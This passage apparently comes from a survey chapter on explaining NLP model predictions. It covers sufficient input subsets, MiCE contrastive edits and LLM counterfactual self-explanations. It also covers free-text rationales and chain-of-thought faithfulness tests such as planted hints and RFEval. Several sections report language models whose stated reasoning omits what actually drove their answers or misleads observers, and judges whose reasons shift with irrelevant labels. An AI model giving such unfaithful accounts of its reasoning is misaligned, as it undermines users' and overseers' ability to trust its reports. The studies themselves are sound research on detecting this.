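Several minimal sets exist whenever a model has more evidence than it needs. Carter and colleagues illustrate this with two idealised models that score separate groups of features. One takes the highest score, like a logical "or", so each group that reaches the threshold is a sufficient subset. The other takes the lowest, like a logical "and", so all the groups together form a single subset. Between these extremes, the number of minimal sets can grow quickly. If a model calls a review positive whenever it contains at least five of ten favourable words, a review containing all ten has 252 minimal sets, and a disjoint collection shows only two of them. A user who sees one set would be wrong to conclude that the other words played no part.

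Checking every combination of p elements means running the model 2ᵖ times. One pass of the backward search takes at most p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 runs. For a review of 145 words, that is 10,585 runs, which is feasible. There are far fewer combinations when the elements are sentences instead of words. An abstract of ten sentences has only 1,024, so one could test them all and list every minimal set, including those that overlap.

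The results depend on the threshold, since a higher τ generally requires more evidence. They also depend on the mask. If the model makes a decision even when everything is masked, the method returns nothing, because no part of the input is responsible for that default decision. FEVER also doesn't require evidence from a system that answers "not enough information", though for a different reason.

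Computed sets often differ from the sets people choose. Carter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict aroma ratings from beer reviews, then gave it only the sentences that annotators had marked as describing the aroma. These sentences were often not enough to preserve its decision. Subsets that were sufficient for one network were also typically insufficient for another trained on the same task. One relied heavily on general praise such as "delicious" and "very nice", while the other used more combinations of words describing the aroma. A set of sentences that convinces an expert is therefore weak evidence about what any particular model needs. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) later adopted the same three conditions for language models that work on software.

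### Sets that guarantee the prediction

A masked text is an odd input, and a model may react to the mask itself. The logical version of sufficiency avoids this by asking whether the kept features guarantee the prediction whatever the rest of the input contains. For a text x and a set S of its elements, the condition is:

f(z) = f(x) for every text z that agrees with x on S

Here f gives the predicted label instead of a confidence. Bassan and colleagues' robust sufficient reason is a version of this in which the replacements stay within a set range.

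The guarantee simplifies the search for a minimal set, which needs only one pass. If S guarantees the label, so does any larger set that contains S, because every text that agrees with x on the larger set also agrees with x on S. The search starts with every element fixed and tries to free each one in turn. If the remaining fixed elements still guarantee the label, the element stays free. Otherwise, the search fixes it again. It never has to reconsider an element, because one that was needed alongside many others is still needed alongside fewer. The result is subset-minimal, but trying the elements in a different order may lead to a different set.

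Each check is difficult because there are too many possible replacements to run the model on each one. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, letting just five words of a text vary allows more than 10²² replacements. A method therefore has to prove something about all of them together.

For fact verification, the guarantee may also be too strong. If someone replaces the commander sentence with "Washington never served in any army", a good system should reconsider its verdict. The soldier and birth sentences therefore don't guarantee the verdict on their own, and the set must also include the commander sentence. The more sensitive a system is to contrary evidence, the closer this set comes to the whole text. Limiting the permitted replacements helps, but the limits then become part of the definition. SciFact's word "implying" suggests a guarantee of this kind, but the expert's judgement is looser.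 When Wadden and colleagues ran their system on claims about the coronavirus, it found one abstract supporting the use of a drug combination and another refuting it.

### VitaminC and the removal test

In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) study sensitivity to changed evidence. Their dataset, VitaminC, pairs claims with two nearly identical sentences, mostly from before and after a Wikipedia edit. In one pair, the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany changes from 349 to 444, so the claim that there have been more than 400 cases is false by the old sentence and true by the new one.

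A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of such cases, and adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%. The lower figure matters for sentence rationales because a system can return the right label and evidence sentence even when the label hardly depends on what the sentence says. Schuster and colleagues point out that earlier datasets supply rationales but do not make a model's verdict rely on them.

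VitaminC also has word-level rationales. Schuster and colleagues modify the definition of Lei and colleagues and look for the smallest set of words in the evidence whose removal changes the label to "not enough information". With mᵢ = 1 for each masked word and 0 for the others, the task is:

minimise Σ mᵢ, subject to the masked sentence giving "not enough information" about the claim

In the German example, "444" passes the removal test, because masking it leaves the sentence reporting an unknown number of cases. It fails the sufficiency test, because "444" alone does not support a claim about coronavirus cases in Germany. Similarly, removing the sentence about Washington's birth leaves the claim unproven, but keeping only that sentence does not prove it. When evidence is redundant, a selection can be sufficient yet fail the removal test. Either sentence about antibiotics is sufficient,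 but a removal rationale has to remove evidence from both. Carter and colleagues object to removal tests because they can produce artefacts that are hard to interpret, and because the selected words still depend on the rest of the text for their effect. The second objection applies to "444", although a reader who can see the whole sentence will probably find the number a better explanation than a longer selection.

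In practice, "the label" in this definition is a classifier's output. One version of the method keeps a trained classifier fixed and trains a second network to choose the mask, so the rationale is tied to that classifier. This version reached an F1 score of 37.3 against words that people had marked in 300 examples. Another version, which also learns from the words that Wikipedia editors had changed, reached 47.4. Its rationales agree more with people's but may be less faithful, because the classifier need not depend on the words that an editor changed.

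*Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) describes VitaminC as extending SciFact's idea so that a rationale can favour one verdict or support an alternative one. This fits the dataset, where one version of a sentence supports a claim and another refutes it. It doesn't fit the VitaminC paper's definition of a rationale, which starts from one verdict and masks words until there is no verdict. To reach the opposite verdict, someone would have to replace the masked words with a different number, which would make it a contrastive edit.

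## When is a change to the input a rationale?

A contrastive edit is a small change to the input that makes the model predict a different, specified label. In the Iran review, replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changed the prediction from negative to positive, which showed that the negative prediction depended on the word "Iran". Researchers who offer such edits as explanations start from a view about what people want to know when they ask why.

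### Why this and not that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller concludes that when people ask why an event happened, they are asking why it happened instead of something else, usually what they had expected. He calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. For example, "because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed. It is a poor answer to why she opened the door instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action equally well.

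A good answer therefore cites what made the difference. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) builds on Lipton's Difference Condition. To explain why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), the condition requires a cause of the fact, together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the foil's not happening. When an image classifier labels a bird as a crow, the bird's beak, feathers and feet all count towards the label. They don't explain why it isn't a magpie, because magpies have them too. A useful answer to that question mentions the magpie's white colouring. This answer is shorter than a full list of causes, and the person giving it doesn't need to know the full list.

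Not all philosophers accept this. Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a longer fact. Lipton replied that answering Temple's version would require explaining both P and not-Q, which is more than the questioner asked for. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions have no foil, as when someone is curious how a fact came about. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben's doubt that contrasts need a new theory, but still recommends contrastive explanations because they are simpler to generate than complete ones. For rationales, this practical argument is enough, because it only requires that users often have a foil in mind.

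Finding out which foil the user has in mind is harder, and Jacovi and Goldberg call the choice non-trivial. If a review classifier has only two labels, the foil must be the one it didn't predict. With more labels, the system has to ask the user or guess.

### How MiCE searches for an edit

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, turned this idea into a method for text. They start with a trained model f, the predictor, which they leave unchanged. For an input x with prediction f(x) = y_p and a chosen foil y_c, they look for an edited text e(x) such that:

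f(e(x)) = y_c

The edit should also be small and fluent. In one example, a model reads a letter to a woman called Ann and answers that she will travel by train. MiCE changes "meet you at the train station" to "meet you at your home on foot", and the answer becomes "on foot".

The edits come from a second model, the editor. Ross and colleagues used T5, a language model pretrained to fill gaps in text, and first trained it further on texts from the predictor's task. For each text, they computed a gradient for every word, which measures how strongly a small change in that word's representation would shift the predictor's score for a label. They hid the words with the largest gradients, between 20% and 55% of the text, put the label in front and trained the editor to restore the hidden words. The editor learned from this which words go with which label. The label could be the gold label or, for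 users without labelled data, the predictor's own output.

The search for an edit then runs as follows:

1. Choose the foil. In the experiments, this was the label with the second-highest probability.
2. Hide some of the words with the largest gradients, write the foil in front and have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Run the predictor on each version. A binary search with four levels, between 0% and 55% of the words, looks for the smallest share of hidden words that still lets the editor reach the foil.
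4. If no version reaches the foil, keep the three that come closest and edit them again, for at most three rounds.

Each round after the first takes 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 fillings and 180 runs of the predictor. A film review took about 15 seconds on average.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on predictors built from RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, and measured flip rate, minimality and fluency. The flip rate is the share of texts for which the search reached the foil. Minimality is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. For fluency, they had another copy of T5 predict each word of a text from the rest, then divided its average error on the edited text by its average error on the original. A value of 1 means that the edited text is as natural as the original by this measure.

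| Dataset | Flip rate | Minimality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, two labels) | 100% | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups (online posts, six topics) | 99.2% | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| RACE (reading comprehension, multiple choice) | 91.5% | 0.331 | 0.981 |

These figures are for editors trained on the predictor's own labels. Training them on gold labels instead raised the flip rate on RACE to 94.5% and otherwise changed little.

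The flip rate alone is a weak measure of success. An editor without the extra training still flipped 99.5% of the film reviews, but it had to change 36.0% of the words. Even the trained editor's 17.3% comes to about 40 words in a 230-word review, which is a lot for a minimal edit. People's edits were only slightly smaller. On 76 reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the gold label, and where the predictor's label also changed, the human edits had a minimality of 0.149 and MiCE's had 0.179. But MiCE changed only about 30% of the original words that people had changed. Ross and colleagues see no reason why the two should match, because the people were editing for the gold label and MiCE was editing for the predictor.

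### What an edit can show that a selection cannot

MiCE changed the prediction for one enthusiastic film review to negative by changing its rating from 7/10 to 4/10, though the rest of the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues suspected that the predictor relied on such ratings. They took the 902 edits with a minimality of 0.05 or less and looked for words that MiCE removed or inserted more often than expected from their frequency in the reviews. For edits towards "negative", the words removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10".

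A snippet rationale could also have revealed this, since "7/10" is in the review, but not a second fault that the researchers planted. In a tenth of the RACE training examples, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the right answer. The model trained on these examples was as accurate as the normal one, at 84%, so its test score did not reveal the fault. However, 17.2% of MiCE's edits for this model contained the phrase. A snippet can only include words already in the text, and this phrase was usually absent.

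An edit also depends on the foil. One of the paper's examples asks where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is the drawer. Deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", while changing "clean" to "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper". Each edit helps explain why the model chose the drawer over one of these alternatives, but not over the other. A sufficient selection has no specific foil, because it has to preserve the prediction against all the alternatives together. Jacovi and Goldberg have proposed contrastive highlights, which are selections made relative to a foil, so a rationale can be contrastive without being an edit.

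Which edit is smallest also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose that changing "disappointed" to "delighted" would make the Iran review positive too. This edit and the change from "Iran" to "Hawaii" are equally small if distance is counted in words, since each replaces one word out of thirteen. If distance is counted in letters, the "delighted" edit takes eight changes and the "Hawaii" edit takes five, so only the "Hawaii" edit is minimal. A measure based on meaning could rank them differently again.

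Finally, researchers have to decide which edited texts to allow. Without a fluency requirement, the smallest edit might be a misspelling that confuses the model. Ross and colleagues want the prediction to change because of what the text says, not because the text is odd, which was also the problem with masks. But they measure fluency with T5, the same pretrained model they used to build the editor. On the 76 reviews, human edits scored 1.01 and MiCE's scored 0.949, which means that MiCE's edits were more predictable to T5. That may be partly because the editor and T5 share a style.

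### Contrastive or counterfactual?

Many researchers call these edits counterfactuals. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which show how to change the input so that the model would favour another label, from contrastive explanations, which explain why the model predicted one label instead of another. An explanation can be both, because "contrastive" refers to the question being answered and "counterfactual" to the form of the answer. A MiCE edit is both, but an edit that can lead to any other label is counterfactual and does not specify a foil, the label the prediction is contrasted with.

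The reverse case, a contrastive explanation without an edited text, comes from Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. Their example is a biography that a model classifies as a dentist's. A neural classifier turns the text into a list of numbers h and scores each label by multiplying h with that label's weights w. To compare "dentist" with "surgeon", only the difference between the two sets of weights matters:

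u = w_dentist − w_surgeon

Jacovi and colleagues project the model's representation of the text onto the direction that separates two labels, such as "dentist" and "surgeon", which discards everything that supports both equally. They then mask words and measure how far the preference for "dentist" over "surgeon" falls. An affiliation with a medical centre may strongly favour "dentist" over "accountant" but hardly favour it over "surgeon". The method produces a ranking of words in the original text and uses the masked texts, which are counterfactual inputs, only to test each word.

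Researchers often use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" much more loosely than this. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* describes the explanations of Jacovi and colleagues as counterfactual. Ross and colleagues note that others call minimal contrastive edits counterfactual explanations, and that methods for producing targeted counterfactuals solve the same task as their own method, MiCE. They chose "contrastive" to promote the wider family of contrastive explanations. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) warns that the terms are not synonymous, although people often use them interchangeably. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the distinction is clear with many classes but blurs with two. That probably explains much of the confusion, since many experiments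 use only two classes, positive and negative reviews.

"Counterfactual" has further meanings. In his survey, Miller uses it only when a cause is absent and calls the outcome that did not happen the "foil", because other authors call both counterfactual. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) uses "counterfactual" for a contrast in which the foil did not occur, as opposed to a comparison of two events that both did, although its title seems to equate "contrastive" and "counterfactual". *CREST* (2023) defines a valid counterfactual as a text that encodes a different label from the original, so validity depends on what the text means and not on what a model predicts. By that standard, the 7/10 review with its new rating is arguably not a valid counterfactual, because it still praises the film, even though it is one of MiCE's best explanations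 of the predictor.

### Objections and replies

Many edits of about the same size may change a prediction, but a user sees only one of them. MiCE also does not guarantee that every part of its edit is necessary. In a RACE passage about a joyride in a small plane, it corrects a wrong answer by changing "two trips" to "two tricks", but it also swaps "answered" and "said", which can hardly matter for the number of flights. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that finding edits in which no smaller part would have been enough takes too much computation. *CREST* reports that optimising for closeness to the original text, as MiCE does, can also make edits less valid, fluent and diverse. The ratings show how much a large collection of edits can reveal. A single successful edit also shows that a change would have altered the prediction, even if other edits would have led to the same foil, but it does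 not show that this change is *the* reason for the prediction.

Others may worry that an edit exploits an oddity of the model, as adversarial examples do. These are tiny changes that make a model err although the right label stays the same, and the new rating of 4/10 looks much like one. Ross and colleagues answer that adversarial examples have to produce an error, whereas contrastive edits may lead to a right or a wrong prediction. More importantly, an explanation meant to be faithful should expose the model's oddities. That reply works for the rating, which was in the review, but less well for the planted phrase, which was not in the original passage and so cannot have caused the original answer. By Lipton's condition, inserting the phrase gives half an explanation, because it identifies something whose absence kept the model from choosing the foil but no cause of the answer it gave.

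The result also depends on the editor, because the search considers only texts that the editor proposes. If the editor never proposes "Hawaii", the search will not reveal the bias against "Iran". The trained and untrained editors needed changes of very different sizes to change the same predictor's output, so the size of the smallest edit found depends on both models. MiCE does use the predictor to guide its edits, with gradients determining where to edit and the output determining when to stop. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) considers MiCE more closely tied to the model than Polyjuice, a general-purpose generator that uses the model's predictions only to filter finished texts.

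### When a model edits its own input

A large language model can classify a text and then try to rewrite it so that the model would have given it another label. Researchers call the result a self-generated counterfactual explanation. To check it, they show the rewritten text to the same model in a new conversation. The counterfactual is valid if the model gives the intended label.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this check on seven models and six datasets. When the researchers simply asked for a rewrite, validity on short film reviews ranged from 42% to 99%. On school mathematics problems, where the model had to change a problem so that its answer became a given number, no model exceeded 13%. For example, Llama 3.1 70B was given a target answer of 25, but the correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model itself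 answered 26. Asking models to pick out their rationale first and change only those words raised one Mistral model's validity on the mathematics problems from 0% to more than 70%, but lowered a small Llama model's validity on the film reviews from 42% to 24%. Validity also changed when the model could still see its first answer and the instruction to rewrite. For one Gemma model given the plain request, it rose from 6% to 85% on the mathematics problems. A check within the same conversation can therefore make a model look far more consistent than it is.

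These tests could not establish whether an edit was minimal, because nobody can try every possible text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided the problem with very small tables. In one task, the model reads a person's age and education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000. The others concern house prices and heart disease, with four features each. Every table contains all combinations of the feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers collected the model's prediction for every case, so they knew exactly which was the nearest case with the opposite prediction. They could then compute how far the model's own counterfactual overshot it:

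excess distance = d(original, model's counterfactual) − d(original, nearest counterfactual)

Here d is Gower's distance, which averages the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range. An excess distance of 1 would be equivalent to changing every feature by its full range.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for a counterfactual without requiring a small change, models usually gave a valid one that changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 reached 100% validity on all three tasks, with excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. Asked to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house in the table in 46% of cases. That choice is bound to change the prediction, but it tells the user almost nothing about where the model's decision boundary lies. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that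 would work, the models often changed too little. On the income task, average validity over the seven models fell from 97% to 36%. The valid answers were close to the boundary, but no model found the nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any task.

Mayne and colleagues then looked for the cause. The trade-off persisted with three other distance measures and twenty wordings of the request. Unstable predictions did not explain it either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, because 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals on the income task stayed invalid under all fifty rewordings of the prediction question. Arithmetic was not the obstacle for the best models, since o3 always picked the closest of four cases correctly. The models did not seem to be predicting their own behaviour. In thirty reasoning traces from one DeepSeek model, the researchers found that it treated the decision boundary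 as that of some external model. Instructions to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

The tables are artificial and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is still worrying because the task was so easy. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse with more features, which make the nearest counterfactual harder to find.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues say that smaller models tend to do better, but in their figures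 for the plain request, the larger model of a family has the higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons. Size therefore probably helps with validity on ordinary text.

Kalyvas and colleagues found that the edits generally stayed close to the original text, but they did not show that the edits were minimal, because they measured distance from the original and not from the nearest edit that would have worked. They also call the flip rate "faithfulness", which overstates what it measures. A model can make a negative review positive by using what it has learned about positive reviews, without any information about how it makes its own decisions.

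In one prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to name its rationale first and then edit those words. The edits became smaller and more often changed words that people had highlighted, but they flipped the prediction less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such edits may reflect the prompt more than the model's decision. Here, too, people's highlights are a misleading guide to what a prediction depended on. Reviews that a model misclassifies would be a more demanding test. To explain its prediction on the Iran review, a model would have to change "Iran", but general knowledge of film reviews would lead it to change "disappointed" instead.

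## Can text that the model writes be a rationale?

A free-text rationale is an explanation in new sentences, so it can state the connection between a word and a prediction and bring in facts that the input doesn't contain. Highlighting "Iran" shows that a prediction depended on that word, and changing it to "Hawaii" confirms this, but neither explains why a country's name should count against a film. Free-text explanations make up a large part of the literature. The 2021 review by Wiegreffe and Marasović lists 27 entries for datasets with free-text explanations and 24 for datasets with highlights.

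### From game moves to pairs of sentences

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, wanted a computer-controlled player to explain its moves in the arcade game Frogger. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and collected 225 moves, each paired with a spoken explanation. They used these to write a grammar that produces similar sentences for any position in the game. They then trained a translation network to produce one of these sentences from the move and descriptions of the positions before and after it.

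On three maps, the network's sentence matched the right rule of the grammar in 69% to 80% of test cases. Always choosing the most common rule would have matched in about 17% to 20%. So the sentences usually suited the situation, but the score doesn't show that they gave the player's reasons. The network receives no information about how the player chose its move, so two players that made the same move for different reasons would get the same explanation. Ehsan and colleagues accept this and aim for plausibility, in the sense used so far. They define rationalization as explaining behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", and they want it to be quick and accessible to people without technical knowledge.

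In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected written explanations for natural language inference, a task in which a system decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Annotators saw both sentences and the gold label, highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. They also had to use other words, because a correct explanation has to connect the highlighted ones. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The explanation reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

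For neutral pairs, annotators could highlight words only in the hypothesis. But highlighting "mother" and "daughter" doesn't show what is missing from the premise. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that only the written explanation justifies a neutral label, and that the highlights were just a step towards writing it.

Camburu and colleagues trained networks on these explanations in two ways. In the first, a network predicted the label and then wrote an explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the prediction. This network labelled 84.0% of the test pairs correctly, but when the researchers read a sample of its explanations for correct predictions, they judged only 35% of them correct, meaning that they were good arguments about the two sentences. In the second, one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from the explanation alone. This resembles the generator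 and encoder of Lei and colleagues, with new sentences instead of selected words. Accuracy fell to 81.7% in the best version, but 64% of the explanations in the sample were correct.

### Extraction as a kind of rationalization

*Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) surveys work from 2007 to early 2022 and finds that researchers had rarely defined "rationalization". It proposes that rationalization "justifies a model's output by providing a natural language explanation". The explanation can consist of fragments of the input (extractive rationalization) or newly generated text (abstractive rationalization), so snippet rationales count as one kind of natural-language explanation.

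This definition fits how many researchers talk, but it doesn't include a test. A justification only needs to be a good argument for the output. Elsewhere, the survey describes rationales as presenting the input features that influenced a prediction, which is a claim that they are faithful. The Frogger explanations fit the definition, but they don't have to present the features that influenced the prediction. Contrastive edits fit neither kind of rationalization, because the edited text is a new input to the model, not an argument for the output.

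### Why the tests for selections do not carry over

To test a snippet rationale, a researcher can keep only the selected words, or delete them, and run the model again. A free-text rationale can't be tested this way because it isn't part of the input. A researcher could delete the input words it mentions, but that is a different test. In another e-SNLI pair, a race dog runs on a track in the premise and around his yard in the hypothesis, and the explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Deleting "track" and "yard" would show whether the model needs those words, but not whether it used the fact that yards don't usually contain race tracks.

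Herrewijnen and colleagues see further problems with deletion for large language models. A model may still predict a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses one, or it may refuse to answer because the text has become unnatural. An unchanged prediction could therefore mean that the explanation was false, or that the model relied on other knowledge once the evidence was removed.

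Giving a model the explanation without the original input changes the task. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested this on commonsense questions. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The researchers trained one model to choose an answer from the explanation and the answer options, and another to use the question as well. On one version of the dataset, accuracy was 68.6% without the question and 80.8% with it. On e-SNLI the gap was about one percentage point, probably because Camburu and colleagues had asked annotators for explanations that made sense on their own.

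An explanation can therefore fail the sufficiency test because its writer assumed that the reader had seen the question. In an even clearer case from Camburu and colleagues, the same correct explanation supports opposite labels. "A woman is a person" explains why the premise "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why that premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

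Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a model's label and explanation are linked, using models that produce both together. They added noise inside the models and checked whether labels and explanations got worse at similar noise levels. They also used gradients to check whether the same input words mattered for the label and the explanation. Their T5-based models did well on both tests. The researchers treat such links as necessary for faithfulness but not as proof of it.

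### Planting a hint or changing the reasoning

A large language model can explain its answers on request (self-explanation) or write out its reasoning step by step before answering (chain of thought). The model generates text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence the answer, but an explanation written afterwards cannot.

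One way to test either kind is to give the model a reason that the researchers know about:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a suggestion that a particular wrong option is right.
3. If the model switches to that option, check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

If a hint changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has omitted a cause of the answer. Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts their finding that suggesting an answer or reordering the options could change a model's answer without any corresponding change in its stated reasoning. The test is convincing because the researchers know one cause of the answer, but it can't assess explanations when the hint fails to change the answer. According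 to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, newer models are swayed by hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to judge.

Another approach is to change the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, asked for an answer without the reasoning, inserted mistakes into it, or paraphrased it. If the answer depends on the reasoning, a mistake should affect the answer and a paraphrase shouldn't. If the model gives the same answer without any reasoning, it may not have needed the reasoning.

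*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts this idea to explanations in general. The model answers a question with its explanation supplied as a supporting paragraph. It then edits the explanation, not the question, to support another label, and answers again in a new session. If the answer changes to that label, the original explanation counts as faithful. This criterion seems too generous, because the model may just be following whatever paragraph it receives.

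### RFEval: planting a flawed argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), published in February, turned this kind of intervention into a benchmark of 7,186 items in seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and legal decisions. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They then used o3 to identify which answer each part of the output supported.

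A model passes on an item if it meets two conditions:

- *Stance consistency.* With and without the planted argument, each part of the output supports the same answer as what came before, or explicitly identifies what was wrong with it.
- *Causal influence.* The planted argument changes the answer that the model's own reasoning supports, or it changes the final answer.

Han and colleagues counted only cases in which the planted argument opposed the model's original reasoning. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of evaluated outputs were unfaithful by this standard. Qwen3-32B had the highest pass rate, at 73.3%, while gpt-oss-120b passed in 27.5% of cases. The average pass rate was 24% for programming, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal decisions. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the pass rate, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51%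 in the other. Han and colleagues suspect that such training rewards correct answers without rewarding coherent reasoning.

Most failures were of consistency. In a typical one, a "silent correction", the model abandons the planted argument and gives the right answer without mentioning the flaw. It is reasonable to call that unfaithful, because the written reasoning no longer leads to the answer. But the formula also fails a model that openly identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer, because a model can pass only if the planted argument changes its reasoning or its answer from the first run. RFEval therefore partly measures how easily a bad argument can mislead a model, and a low score doesn't always indicate a fault in the model.

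### Helping an observer predict the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the February 2026 study in which models predicted the behaviour of other models, doesn't plant anything. Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The test then has four steps:

1. Find a real case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
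2. Show a second model, the predictor, both cases and the first model's answer to the original one. The predictor guesses the first model's answer to the new case.
3. Have the predictor guess again, this time with the explanation.
4. Compare both guesses with what the first model actually answers.

The score expresses the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

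If explanations raised a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score would be 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, employment and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

To check whether any sensible explanation of the answer would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but about nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a different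 model. Most of the score therefore reflects how well an explanation describes behaviour that similar models share, rather than what only the model itself could report.

Some explanations were also much worse than average. Between about 6% and 15%, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve.

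### Judges and their labels

Developers often use language models as judges to compare texts and explain which is better. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) tested whether irrelevant labels affect the verdicts and explanations. In most of the experiments, a judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older summarising system. The researchers kept the texts fixed while they hid the labels, showed them, swapped them or replaced them with meaningless badges. A reliable judge should give the same verdict and essentially the same explanation every time, which they call cue invariance.

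The judges were five small open models. When they gave a verdict directly and explained it afterwards, they almost never declared a tie, even though the two summaries had the same content and no labels. They declared many more ties when they were first asked to comment on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In another test, the researchers showed the judges swapped labels and then revealed the correct ones. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, while those that had to write down their evidence and commit to it before scoring changed 5% to 22%.

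The large difference between the two procedures suggests that judges can adapt their reasons to a verdict unless something ties those reasons to the evidence. However, swapped labels alone hardly moved the direct verdicts in the direction the labels favoured, so some of the later changes may have come from asking the judges to reconsider. The study doesn't give confidence intervals. It also reports that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict did not, with average distances of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the study's formula, distances that large would require explanations of the same pair of summaries to have strongly negative similarity, which is hard to believe, so the verdict changes are better evidence.

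### Different tests, different verdicts

Suppose a judge prefers one summary because of its label, and its explanation mentions the label as the reason. The explanation passes the hint test, and it would probably also help an observer predict the judge's verdict with the labels swapped. But the judge fails cue invariance, because an irrelevant label decided the outcome. Another judge might ignore labels and always give the same invented reason for its verdicts. It would pass cue invariance, and the hint test would never detect that the reason was invented.

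The two studies from February also reach different verdicts for this reason. A model that silently corrects a planted error fails in RFEval, even if its ordinary explanations help an observer. A model can also follow its written reasoning closely on one question but mislead an observer about the next, as GPT-5.2 did about swerving. Qwen3-32B did well in both studies, with a pass rate of 73.3% in RFEval and a normalised gain of 35.6% in the other. But these figures can't be compared to see which shows more faithfulness, because the pass rate is a share of outputs and the gain is a share of possible improvement.

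Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), found that such disagreements can arise even on the same data. Sun examined whether training a model to do better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness also improves its results on others, and recommends reporting several measures together. This is sound advice for free-text rationales, because neither the hint test nor the observer test can replace the other. The hint test can show that an explanation left out a cause, and the observer test can show that explanations are useful on average.

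### Two meanings of "rationalization"

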